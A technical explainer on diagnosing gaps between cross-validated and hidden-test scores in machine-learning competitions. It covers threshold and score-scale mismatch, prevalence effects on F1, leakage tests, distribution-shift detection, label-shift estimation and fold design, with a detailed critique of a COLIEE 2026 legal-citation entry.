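Teams tune a threshold on the fold models' scores during cross-validation, but they usually submit a refitted model or an average of several models. If the submitted classifier's scores are distributed differently (a score-scale mismatch), the same threshold will flag a different share of posts, even when the test posts are just like the training posts.

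Averaging tends to pull scores towards the middle. Suppose five fold models give a harmful post probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the tuned threshold is 0.80. In cross-validation, only one model scores the post, and three of the five would flag it, so it would probably be caught. The submitted system averages all five probabilities, gets 0.79, and misses the post.

With a low threshold, averaging can have the opposite effect. Suppose the threshold for a rare class is 0.10, which the F1 rule can produce, and the five models give a harmless post scores of 0.45, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. Only one model would produce a false positive on its own, but the average is 0.12, so the submitted system produces one too. Averaging usually improves the ranking of the items, so AUC may rise while false positives increase.

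A refitted model may instead become more confident than the fold models were, since it trains on more data, often without a held-out fold for early stopping. Its scores then lie closer to 0 and 1, so the tuned threshold gives a different trade-off between precision and recall. Changing the number of votes can have a similar effect. The GermEval system used three votes in cross-validation and nine on the test, which lowered the share of ordinary voters needed for a rare label.

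Steigerwald and colleagues discarded any candidate system whose predicted share of the majority class on the test tweets was far below that class's share in the training data. This check needs no test labels and catches gross over-flagging from any cause, but it works only if the test set has roughly the same prevalence as the training data.

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1*, suspected a mismatch of this kind. Their task was to find the earlier cases that a court decision cites, after the organisers had removed the citations. A first search stage selected 200 candidate cases per decision, and a classifier then chose among them. In training, they added 3,484 cited cases that the search had missed and tuned the threshold on these enriched candidates. They could not add missed cases to the test candidates, so they expected lower scores and too few predictions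 on the test, and they submitted runs at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Precision, CV → test | Recall, CV → test | False-positive bias, CV → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.264 → 0.160 | 0.310 → 0.199 | 1.17 → 1.24 |
| 0.547 | 0.368 → 0.195 | 0.270 → 0.146 | 0.73 → 0.75 |
| 0.700 | 0.472 → 0.220 | 0.192 → 0.093 | 0.41 → 0.42 |

The last column does not support their suspicion. A threshold that has become too strict lowers both recall and the number of flagged items, and normally leaves precision unchanged or raises it. Here, precision and recall fell by similar proportions at all three thresholds, and the system flagged almost the same number of cases per true citation as before, but more of them were wrong. Even at the strictest threshold, 78% of the flagged cases were wrong, which means many of the errors had high scores.

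Cho and colleagues later tested how well a threshold transfers by tuning it on 200 decisions and applying it to 401 more recent ones. This gave an F1 of 0.345, only 0.007 below the 0.352 given by the oracle threshold, the best one for those 401 decisions. They left the added cases out of this test, so it doesn't measure the mismatch they originally had in mind. But the result and the stable number of flagged cases together make the threshold an unlikely explanation for a fall in F1 from 0.311 to 0.167 at the same setting.

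### When AUC holds and F1 falls

AUC can stay high while F1 falls sharply, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on prevalence. Hinduja and colleagues observed this in leave-one-dataset-out tests of facial action unit detectors on five video datasets, where they kept the threshold at 0.5.

For the action unit that raises the cheeks, the AUC was 0.837 on a held-out dataset of people in pain, but the F1 was only 0.419. On another held-out dataset, the AUC was 0.931 and the F1 was 0.848. Raised cheeks occur in 11.5% of the frames in the pain dataset and 49.8% in the other.

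The prevalence formula can be used to estimate how much of this difference comes from class shares alone. If precision and recall were both 0.848 at 49.8% prevalence, the false-positive rate was about 15%. With the same recall and false-positive rate at 11.5% prevalence, F1 would be 0.56. So roughly two thirds of the fall from 0.848 to 0.419 could be due to prevalence, and the rest to a worse ranking or a poorly placed threshold. This estimate is rough because the two results come from models with different training data.

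On average, F1 fell on the unfamiliar datasets for ten of the 12 action units, and each time it fell by more than AUC did. For tightening the eyelids, F1 dropped by 0.386 and AUC by 0.027. For raising the upper lip, the drops were 0.472 and 0.071. But for pressing the lips together, F1 rose by 0.090, so an unfamiliar dataset doesn't always lower it. (The two metrics are not quite comparable in size, since a useful classifier's AUC lies between 0.5 and 1.)

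Hinduja and colleagues conclude that the best threshold probably depends strongly on the dataset. That is plausible, but a new threshold might not have helped the raised-cheek detector much. If the scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread, no threshold can give a classifier with an AUC of 0.837 an F1 above about 0.47 at 11.5% prevalence. The detector's F1 of 0.419 was already close to that. When positives are rare, the highest F1 possible at a given AUC is much lower, so a high AUC with a low F1 does not prove that the threshold is at fault.

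AUC can also completely hide a failure on rare positives. Suppose 20 of 10,000 posts are harmful and the classifier's AUC is 0.95. On average, 5% of the harmless posts, or 499, rank above each harmful one. If all 20 harmful posts rank at about that position, a moderator has to read more than 500 posts to find them, and precision is about 4%. On the pain dataset, only 1.1% of frames show a raised upper lip, and the detector's F1 for it was 0.036. Flagging every frame would have given an F1 of 0.022.

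Verma also reports average precision in the fake-news audit because it is more informative than AUC when the positive class is rare. Average precision falls sharply when many negatives rank near the top. But it also depends on prevalence, as in the chest X-ray challenge, so a drop between cross-validation and the test may reflect only a smaller share of positives.

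## How can a team find out what caused its gap?

A bug, a lucky choice between systems, a leak, a smaller share of positives and a badly placed threshold can each produce the same fall in F1. A team that knows only its two scores can't tell these causes apart, but it can run further tests. Starting with the easiest tests makes sense because they may make the others unnecessary.

1. Rule out bugs in the submission and the scoring.
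2. Compare the gap with its error bars.
3. Rerun cross-validation with grouped folds, then with nested ones.
4. Test whether the test data differ from the training data.

### Bugs, chance and stricter splits

A team can check for bugs by running labelled data through its whole submission process. It removes the labels from one fold and predicts them with the model that did not train on that fold, using the script that produced the official submission. It then scores the output file with the organisers' scoring script. The result should equal the fold's CV score. If it is much lower, the script may be pairing predictions with the wrong items, swapping two label names or preprocessing the texts differently than in cross-validation. This test doesn't catch mistakes in training, such as the dummy labels that Syed and Pedersen found in their validation split, so the team should also read a few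 items and labels from every split.

If the code is sound and the gap is within the combined margin of error of the two scores, chance alone may explain it. The margin depends on the number of independent units, which can be far smaller than the number of items. *Model validation in machine learning* approximates the effective sample size as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of items, m is the number of items per person and ρ is the correlation between items from the same person. With 600 recordings from 30 people and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is about 48.

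For a gap larger than chance, the team can tighten its cross-validation one change at a time. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Procedure | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds, preprocessing and tuning on all the data | 0.82 | |
| Preprocessing repeated inside each fold | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Each author's posts kept in one fold | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Tuning repeated inside each fold (nested CV) | 0.74 | −0.02 |
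| Official test | 0.70 | −0.04 |

In this example, leakage and selection account for about 0.08 of the 0.12 gap, and distribution shift or chance accounts for the rest. The 0.05 for grouping by author counts towards the gap only if the test authors are new. If they also appear in the training data, random folds gave the more relevant score, and the team needs another explanation for that part of the gap. Each change in score is also uncertain because each run uses new folds.

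*Model validation in machine learning* also recommends shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis, including preprocessing and feature selection. No model can predict random labels, so the AUC should fall to about 0.5. A score well above that points to a leak.

To test for a leak between posts by the same author, the team can draw one random label per author, give it to all of that author's posts, and cross-validate with random folds. If the score is still good, the model is recognising authors. Shuffling labels post by post can hide this leak, because an author's other posts then no longer predict the label. Reposts need the same test, with one random label for all copies of a text.

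### What unlabelled test items can show

Organisers often release the test texts without labels, so a team can check for distribution shift in several ways. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.08 in cross-validation, on data with 30% positives. On the test set, 12% of the items are positive, recall is 0.80 and the false-positive rate is 0.15. F1 falls from 0.835 to 0.552, but until the organisers release the labels, the team can see only the texts and its own predictions.

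The simplest check is to compare the share of items the system flags in cross-validation and on the test set. The share is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.08, or 31.1%, in cross-validation and 22.8% on the test set. With 1,000 test items the margin is about ±2.6 points, so the drop is larger than sampling error would explain. A fair comparison uses the fold models to label the test items, one model at a time, because a refitted model or an average of several can flag a different share even if the data haven't shifted.

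The share of items flagged can stay the same even when something has changed. If the false-positive rate in the example had risen to 0.24, the system would have flagged 30.7% of the test items, almost the same share as in cross-validation, because the extra false alarms would have made up for the missing positives. F1 would have been only 0.45.

Comparing the full distribution of scores uses more information than counting flags. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated many kinds of shift on two image datasets, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class. The best method overall compared a classifier's output probabilities on validation and test images. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 test images and 79% with 10,000. Removing part of one class was among the hardest shifts to detect, with a detection rate of 7% with 100 images and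 70% with 10,000. A change in class shares can therefore easily go undetected when the test set is small.

Pintelas and Livieris reduce the comparison to one number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's output probabilities on the validation and test data. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They treat a high value as a warning that the validation score is unreliable, though it can't show whether the test score will be higher or lower.

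#### A classifier that tells training from test items

A team can also train a second classifier to predict whether an item comes from the training or the test set. Rabanser and colleagues split both sets in half, train this classifier on the first halves and apply it to the second. If the two sets come from the same distribution and are equally large, the classifier should be right about half the time, and a binomial test shows whether it does significantly better. Practitioners call this adversarial validation, and *Gate AI* (2026) gives an AUC of about 0.5 as the target.

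The method needs a fair amount of data. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, it detected only 21% of the shifts with 100 test images, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. It also ranks the test items by how little they resemble the training data, so a team can read the most unusual posts and often see what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues also applied it to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found a difference between the official training and test sets. Researchers had assumed that both sets came from one distribution. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set and were more open in the test set.

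This classifier can indicate a shift that doesn't exist. Suppose the organisers drew the training and test authors at random from one population, with no author in both sets. If the team splits the posts at random, the classifier can learn individual authors' styles and use them to recognise their other posts as training or test items. Keeping each author's posts in the same half of the split prevents this.

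Even a real difference may be harmless. The sixes hardly affected accuracy. In another dataset, where the training and test images showed objects from different angles, Rabanser and colleagues easily detected the shift but found no loss of accuracy. The size of an input shift is also a poor guide to the size of the gap. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists three prediction tasks that had the same measured input shift, but their changes in accuracy between validation and test ranged from −8.7 to +63.4 points.

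Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift does harm by labelling the items that look most like test items and testing the original classifier on them. In their experiments, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 test items. Competition rules may forbid labelling test items by hand before the deadline. No method that uses only the texts can detect a new labelling rule.

#### Distances between embeddings

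An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A team can use embeddings to measure how far each test post is from its five nearest training posts, and compare this with how far each training post is from the five other training posts nearest to it. If the test posts are clearly farther away, they probably contain unfamiliar material.

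This comparison misses changes in the mix of topics. If the training posts cover ten topics and the test posts cover only the hardest one, every test post still has close neighbours in the training set. The maximum mean discrepancy, which Rabanser and colleagues also tested, can detect such a change because it compares the two sets as a whole. It adds the average similarity within the training set to the average similarity within the test set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is near zero if both sets come from the same distribution. Both measures depend on the embedding, which may encode a post's topic well but its tone badly.

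#### Estimating the test prevalence

Some researchers simply use the share of flagged items as an estimate of prevalence, a method that *Does quantification without adjustments work?* calls "Classify & Count". In the example it gives 22.8%, almost twice the true 12%. The usual adjustment starts from the fact that flagged items are either true positives or false alarms. If s is the share flagged and q the unknown prevalence, then s = qR + (1 − q)F, and so

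q = (s − F) / (R − F)

The team takes recall R and the false-positive rate F from its out-of-fold predictions. If only prevalence had changed in the example, the system would have flagged 17.2% of the test items, and the formula would have given the correct prevalence, (0.172 − 0.08) / 0.77 = 0.12. The system actually flagged 22.8%, and the formula gives 0.19 because the false-positive rate also rose and the extra false alarms inflate the estimate.

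Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes by solving a set of linear equations built from the confusion matrix. They prove that the estimate approaches the true class shares as the data grow, under three assumptions. Items of each class must look the same in training and test data, every class in the test data must occur in the training data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that R and F differ. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. They point out that the task is impossible without any assumption about what has stayed the same.

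A weak classifier makes the estimate very noisy. Because the calculation divides by R − F, a one-point error in the share flagged changes the estimate by 1.3 points in the example, but by 5 points for a classifier with a recall of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can similarly amplify small errors in its entries. For a class with only 27 training examples, recall is so uncertain that the estimate may be useless.

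*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that uses predicted probabilities instead of labels. It also describes the main alternative, the iterative procedure by Saerens and colleagues. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), this procedure was among the best when only prevalence changed, but all the tested methods became markedly worse when the items within each class also changed.

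A team can partly check that assumption by repeating the estimate at several thresholds. If only prevalence has changed, the estimates should agree, apart from noise. In the example, if the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the formula gives 30% at a loose threshold (CV recall 0.97), 19% at the original threshold and 12% at a strict one (CV recall 0.50). Such a disagreement shows that something besides prevalence has changed, but the team still can't tell from it which estimate to trust.

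### Splitting the loss once the labels are out

With the test labels, the team can measure prevalence, recall and the false-positive rate. It can then change them step by step in the formula for precision and see how much F1 falls each time. It also needs the saved scores to examine the ranking and the threshold. The third row below again assumes normally distributed scores, but a real team would try every threshold on its test scores.

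| | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 30% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.835 |
| Test prevalence, everything else as in CV | 12% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.698 |
| Test scores, oracle threshold | 12% | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.607 |
| Test scores, submitted threshold | 12% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.552 |

Prevalence alone lowers F1 by 0.137, about half of the total drop of 0.283. The classifier also ranks the test items less well, with AUC falling from 0.96 to 0.91, and F1 at the oracle threshold is 0.091 lower than prevalence would explain. The remaining 0.055 comes from using the submitted threshold instead of the oracle one. The oracle threshold is chosen to maximize F1 on the same test items, so on a small test set it partly fits chance and exaggerates the loss due to the threshold.

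These shares depend on the order of the steps. If recall and the false-positive rate change first, F1 falls to 0.744, and prevalence then accounts for 0.192 of the drop, or 68% instead of 48%. Neither order is more correct, so a team should report both. Other stepwise methods also depend on the order. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) describes the standard split, which changes the inputs first and the relation between inputs and labels second. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit scoring, tests for a change in the mix of customers, then for covariate shift, and attributes the remainder to the model.

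The effect of a change in class balance also depends on the metric. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, reducing the share of positives from 30% to 12% raises accuracy from 89.9% to 91.2% but lowers F1 by 0.137. For macro-F1, the team has to repeat the calculation for each class.

A loss of ranking quality can still have several causes, including unfamiliar texts, a leak in cross-validation and a new labelling rule. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the main cause of lost performance across many real datasets. To check for such a change, a team can mix some of its false positives with other test items and relabel them all under the training guidelines, without seeing the official labels. If many of the false positives are relabelled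 as positive, the labelling rule has probably changed.

Sometimes a team can explain most of the gap by comparing the number of correct answers per case in the development and test sets. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes an entry to the COLIEE 2026 task of finding the paragraphs that support a legal conclusion. Its F1 was 0.764 on the development set and 0.338 on the test set. The team had instructed the language model to choose at most one paragraph per case because the development cases had 1.22 correct paragraphs on average. The test cases had 2.94, so even a perfect system limited to one paragraph per case could not have scored above 0.508.

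After the labels came out, they changed only this instruction, and the same model scored 0.549. They also sorted the 230 correct paragraphs that the submitted system had missed. It missed 122 because of the limit of one per case, 61 because the model chose a wrong paragraph, and 47 because it chose none. They attribute the entire gap to the number of correct paragraphs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 0.549 is still well below 0.764. Counting the system's predictions on the unlabelled test cases would not have helped, since the system could never return more than one per case.

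### The ABAI study at COLIEE 2026

Cho and colleagues made the most thorough published attempt to explain a gap between cross-validated and test scores. Their team, ABAI, entered the COLIEE 2026 task of finding the earlier cases that a court decision cites. Their system uses a keyword search to select 200 candidate cases for each decision, and several models then score each pair of decision and candidate. A final classifier combines 34 features, including those scores, into one probability, and the system predicts a citation for every pair above the threshold.

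The team's headline figures are a cross-validated F1 of 0.311 and a test F1 of 0.177, but they come from different thresholds. The best cross-validated score used a threshold of 0.547, and the best test run used 0.400. At the same threshold, F1 fell from 0.311 in cross-validation to 0.167 on the test set at 0.547, from 0.285 to 0.177 at 0.400, and from 0.273 to 0.131 at 0.700.

In their workshop paper, Cho and colleagues proposed three causes for the gap: the search found only 57.8% of the true citations, citation practice had changed over time, and the threshold suited only training data to which they had added the citations the search missed. They later tested these ideas on the 2,001 training decisions and found no support for a change over time or a bad threshold.

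- **Time.** They divided the decisions into four periods, using case numbers as a stand-in for dates, and predicted each period from the other three. F1 was 0.327, 0.330, 0.344 and 0.349 from oldest to newest, a spread of 0.022. The newest period, which most resembles the official test, had the highest score.
- **Threshold.** The transfer test described earlier, on the 401 newest decisions, showed a loss of only 0.007 compared with the oracle threshold.
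- **Query text.** They also checked whether the 400 test decisions were unusual. The average similarity to the five nearest training decisions was 0.829 for test decisions and 0.823 for training decisions. With a second embedding model, both averages were 0.798.

The similarity check could have missed a change in the mix of legal areas, but such a change can't explain much of the gap. The system found 22% of the citations overall and about 20% in administrative and immigration cases, its weakest large areas. Even a test set drawn entirely from those areas would have lowered recall only slightly.

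#### What the error counts show

The 401 newest training decisions contain 1,643 true citations, of which the system found 369 and missed 1,274. Half of the missed citations (637) were not among the 200 candidates, and the other half were candidates but scored below the threshold. The cross-encoder, the language model that reads both texts together, contributes most to the system's performance, but it scored only about 50 of the 200 candidates to save computing time. In a sample of 100 decisions, it never scored about a third of the true citations among the candidates.

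The system also flagged 762 wrong cases, two thirds of all its predictions. Of these, 598 had a score above 0.9 and 651 were among the top five candidates. Cho and colleagues conclude that the classifier is "confident and wrong" about cases that merely resemble precedents. The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because every flagged case had to score above the experiment's threshold of 0.88.

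These counts do not match the F1 of 0.345 that Cho and colleagues report for the same 401 decisions. With 369 correct flags, 1,131 flags in total and 1,643 true citations, F1 is 2 × 369 / (1,131 + 1,643), or 0.266. It comes to 0.345 only if the calculation leaves out the 637 citations that the search missed, but the official score includes such citations.

If Cho and colleagues calculated the cross-validated 0.311 in the same way, the comparable figure would be about 0.22, and nearly two thirds of the fall from 0.311 to 0.167 would come from the scoring method. The search limit would then be the main cause of the gap after all. This is an inference, because their paper doesn't make clear how the cross-validated score was calculated. They compare the cross-validated recall of 0.270 with the search limit of 57.8%, as if recall were measured over all citations. But they describe the candidates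 behind the cross-validated score in one place as search results only and in another as including the added citations.

How much the false positives increased depends on what CV recall measures. If it covers all citations, the system made 1.1 correct and 1.9 wrong predictions per decision in cross-validation, compared with 0.6 correct and 2.6 wrong on the test. If it covers only the citations that the search found, the CV figures become 0.6 correct and 1.1 wrong, so the system found as many citations on the test as in cross-validation but made more than twice as many false positives. It would also have flagged nearly twice as many cases per decision on the test, so the number of flagged cases would no longer be evidence against a threshold problem. A stricter threshold would still not have helped, since the run at 0.700 had the lowest test score of the three.

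#### Four results that reversed

Cho and colleagues also report four results that changed completely when they corrected a mistake in their own evaluation.

| Finding | Mistake | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of F1 from a transferred threshold | Tuned on the scores of fold models, applied to a model trained on more data | 0.188 → 0.007 |
| Share of citations found by an embedding search | The model read only the opening of each judgment | 0.435 → 0.611 |
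| Effect on F1 of counting how often a case is cited | The count included the citation to be predicted | −0.180 → +0.014 |
| Difference between test and training decisions | Claimed without a test | assumed → none found |

The 0.188 would have confirmed their published explanation, and they found the mistake only because they kept checking. In the citation-count experiment, comparing feature values exposed the problem. Every true citation in the training part had a count above zero, but only 37% did in the held-out part. Any team can compare its most important features this way before it trusts a change in its score.

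The corrected 0.007 shows that a threshold can transfer well if the team tunes and applies it with the same model. But the submitted threshold came from cross-validation, and it is unclear whether the models from cross-validation also scored the test cases.

#### The remaining suspects

The main possible cause that Cho and colleagues left untested is the pool of cases that the system searched. All their internal tests used 9,556 documents, whereas the official test used 1,848. They argue that their data can't reproduce this difference, but they could have reproduced the difference in size by searching only the true citations and a random sample of the other documents.

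A smaller pool should make the search easier, since 200 candidates are 11% of 1,848 documents but only 2% of 9,556. It could still cause classification errors, because several of the classifier's features compare a candidate with the others for the same decision, and a mediocre candidate stands out more when most of the others are poor matches.

Another team's results make the pool a less likely explanation. Alshehri and colleagues entered the same task with a similar final classifier, also with 34 features. They list 7,708 training candidates and 1,848 test candidates. These add up to exactly 9,556, so the ABAI pool probably contained both sets. Their F1 fell from 0.357 on the development set to 0.314 on the test set, and their development score was 0.312 before they added the rest of the training data. A change that made the test much harder for everyone would probably have lowered their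 score more. But their system always returns five cases per decision, so changes in the scale of the scores can't affect it in the same way.

The gap could also come from a leak through stacking. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned the cross-encoder on true citations and passed its scores to the final classifier. They state that their graph network produced out-of-fold predictions, but they don't say this about the cross-encoder. If the cross-encoder was trained on all 2,001 decisions, its scores would be unrealistically accurate on those decisions but not on the test decisions. The internal F1 tests would not have revealed this leak, because they all used training decisions and a complete run took about 25 seconds without a graphics processor, which is far too short to retrain the cross-encoder.

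This too is an inference, and some of the evidence counts against a severe leak. The cross-encoder ranked the training candidates only moderately well, and it gave a true citation a score of 0.045 in the one example that Cho and colleagues describe in detail. A model that had memorised its training pairs would have done better. A team could settle the question by retraining the cross-encoder in folds, or by shuffling the true citations before training it and checking whether the final classifier still beats chance.

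In another competition too, a team's internal tests failed to reproduce the result of the official test. *Dense Feature Representation over Sequence Modeling* (2026) describes an entry to KDD Cup 2026 with an AUC of 0.842 in validation and 0.828 on the test. A change meant to reduce memorisation lowered the validation AUC by 0.0003 but raised the test AUC by 0.0006. The team suspected the random split and tried splitting by time instead, but the change still appeared to hurt performance. Differences this small could be noise, although four runs that encouraged memorisation showed the opposite pattern, with better validation scores and worse test scores.

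Cho and colleagues say that participants never received the test labels. However, *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, the winning team's paper, reports that the team's searches found 83% and 85% of the true citations in the test set within the first 200 candidates. Calculating those figures requires the labels. If the labels are now available, the ABAI team could start by counting how many test citations its own search missed.

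## How should cross-validation be set up to predict the hidden test score?

Each held-out fold should differ from its training folds in the way the hidden test set differs from the released data. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends first deciding what will be new when the model is used, then choosing the number of folds. Cho and colleagues ran many experiments after the competition and still couldn't determine what had caused the gap between their cross-validated and test scores. A team can avoid some of that trouble by choosing folds this way before it submits.

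| What is new in the test set | How to make the folds |
|---|---|
| Only the items, cut from the same shuffled pool | Random folds, stratified by class |
| Authors, patients or threads | Grouped folds, with all of a person's items in one fold |
| The period | Train on earlier items, score on later ones |
| Platforms, hospitals or datasets | Leave out one whole source at a time |

The team can often tell from the task description which row applies. If not, it can compare the unlabelled test texts with the training data or ask the organisers.

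If folds are split by date, the gap between training and scoring posts should also match the gap between the released posts and the test posts. Suppose the released posts run from January to June and the test posts are from September, a gap of two months. The team could train on January and February and score on May, then train on January to March and score on June. This is a realistic test, but the score may be too low because the fold models train on two or three months of data and the submitted model trains on six.

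A team that tunes anything should use nested cross-validation, with the inner folds split the same way as the outer ones. If only the outer folds keep each author's examples together, the outer score is still sound, but the search will favour settings that help the model recognise authors. Nesting adds little if the team fixed every choice in advance.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) describes a form of nesting that needs less compute, with a single training-validation split inside each outer training part instead of a full inner cross-validation. With five outer folds and 50 candidates, this takes 5 × (50 + 1) = 255 training runs, compared with 1,255 for full nesting. The choice of candidate is noisier, but it still doesn't use the outer fold.

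### Holding out whole sources

*Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with 600 medical examinations, 200 from each of three centres. Ten-fold cross-validation with the centres mixed gives an accuracy of 93.0%. Holding out whole centres gives 76.7% overall, with 89% for the first centre, 80% for the second and 61% for the third. The false-positive rate rises from 6% to 21%. The data are constructed for teaching, so the size of these differences is not evidence about real hospitals.

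The guide warns that these results do not show how the model would do at a fourth centre. The sample size is three, however many examinations each centre contributes. An ordinary 95% interval for the average centre would run from 41% to 112%, which is useless, so it makes more sense to report the three accuracies separately.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, made the same comparison on real data consisting of 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They treated each source in turn as the hidden test set and estimated the score from the other four in two ways, by stratified four-fold cross-validation and by leaving out one source at a time. The errors below are the estimated AUC minus the AUC on the hidden source, averaged over the diagnoses. The typical error is the root mean square over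 the five hidden sources.

| Model | Mean error, random folds | Mean error, sources held out | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, sources held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Holding out sources removed most of the bias. It reduced the typical error less, and that error matters more to a team with only one hidden test set. For the residual network, the estimates were about right on average only because large errors in both directions cancelled. Five hidden sources are also too few to measure a bias precisely, and three of the five were Chinese.

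### When held-out sources are the wrong match

Leaving out whole sources gives too low an estimate if part of the test set comes from sources that are also in the training data. Four of the five sources above came from the PhysioNet/CinC Challenge 2021, a competition on classifying heart recordings. The organisers had split two of these four into training, validation and test parts, so ordinary folds are the better match for test recordings from those two. Leinonen and colleagues likewise recommend ordinary folds when several hospitals develop a model for their own use.

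If a team knows what share r of the test items comes from known sources, it can combine the two estimates:

expected accuracy = r × (accuracy with mixed sources) + (1 − r) × (accuracy with sources held out)

With r = 0.5, the three-centre example gives about 85%. The guide advises against averaging the two scores because they measure different things. That advice is sound when r is unknown, and the team should then report both scores.

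The smaller training set also lowers the score. With three centres, each model trains on 400 examinations when a centre is held out, but on 540 in ten-fold cross-validation. Leinonen and colleagues warn that the estimate can be too pessimistic with only two or three sources, because holding one out removes much of the variety. A team can check the effect of training-set size by cutting the training sets for the mixed folds to 400 examinations as well. If accuracy stays near 93%, the smaller number of examinations does not explain the lower held-out-centre score, although the loss of variety still could.

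Sheridan (2013) tested models that predict the activity of chemical compounds and found that random splits overestimated performance on later compounds, while leaving out whole classes of compounds underestimated it. Splitting by time gave the closest estimate.

Researchers who make maps from scattered measurements use distance to match the folds to the prediction task. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an algorithm, kNNDM, that measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point. It then assigns the folds so that held-out points are about as far from the nearest point in their own training data. A team could try this with distances between text embeddings, though these distances may be a poor guide to how hard a post is to classify.

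No split can reproduce a difference between training and test data that is larger than any within the released data. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) compared several kinds of cross-validation on simulated mapping tasks. Spatial folds underestimated performance when the new locations were similar to the sampled ones. When the locations differed most, every method overestimated it, including those designed for new areas. Even the leave-one-dataset-out score for malicious prompts could be too high for a very unusual new dataset.

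### Predicting the score and choosing the system

A split that predicts the test score better doesn't necessarily choose a better system. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested splits for both purposes. One experiment used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, with one style hidden for testing. The best of 100 configurations had an accuracy of 94.4% in validation on a mix of the known styles, but 73.5% on the hidden style. Validation on held-out known styles gave a score of 65.6%, and the configuration it chose reached 73.4% on the hidden style. This score was much closer to the test result, though too low, partly because it was designed to give extra weight to the worst style. On product reviews the errors were smaller, 4.7 points too high with mixed products and 3.2 points too low with held-out ones.

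Yet the two methods chose about equally good configurations. Zaveri then developed a new selection rule on two image datasets and finalized it before testing it on two others. The rule kept the 16 best of 64 configurations by ordinary validation, then chose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out sources after subtracting a penalty for uneven results. It did better than ordinary validation on five of 14 hidden domains and worse on nine. The average gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0.

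These candidates were settings of a single model. Holding out sources may matter more when choosing between different kinds of system. In Verma's fake-news audit, for example, random folds would have favoured DistilBERT over the word-count classifier, even though the word-count classifier did far better on new subjects. A sensible compromise is to tune settings with ordinary grouped folds, then compare the few finalists on held-out sources.

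### Weighting the held-out items

Sometimes the released data contain the same kinds of items as the test set, but in different proportions. A team can then keep its folds and change how much each held-out item counts. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) introduced in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiplies the loss on each held-out item x by

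w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

The loss can be any measure of error on a single item, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The weight is large for items that are more common in the test data than in the training data. When we average the weighted loss over the training distribution, p_train cancels:

∫ w(x) · loss(x) · p_train(x) dx = ∫ loss(x) · p_test(x) dx

The weighted estimate is therefore correct on average for the fold models. This requires that a given text would get the same label in both datasets and that the weights are finite and known.

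Suppose a team has 800 forum posts and 200 chat messages, but 70% of the test items are chat messages. Its classifier's cross-validated accuracy is 90% on forum posts and 70% on chat messages.

1. The ordinary estimate is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86.
2. Each forum post gets the weight 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each chat message gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.
3. The weighted errors add up to 80 × 0.375 + 60 × 3.5 = 240. Divided by 1,000 items, that is an error of 0.24, or an accuracy of 0.76.

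The estimate falls by ten points although no prediction has changed. It is also less certain, because most of it now depends on 200 messages. If the items are independent, its 95% margin is about ±4.5 points, compared with ±2.1 before. To get an F1 score, the team can sum the items' weights in each cell of the confusion matrix instead of counting the items, though the proof covers only average losses.

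Two groups rarely capture all the ways real texts differ, so the weights can instead come from a classifier trained to tell training items from test items. If the classifier gives a training item probability q of coming from the test set, and the two sets are the same size, the item's weight is q/(1 − q). This weighting fails when the classifier is very accurate, because most training items then get weights near zero and a few get very large ones.

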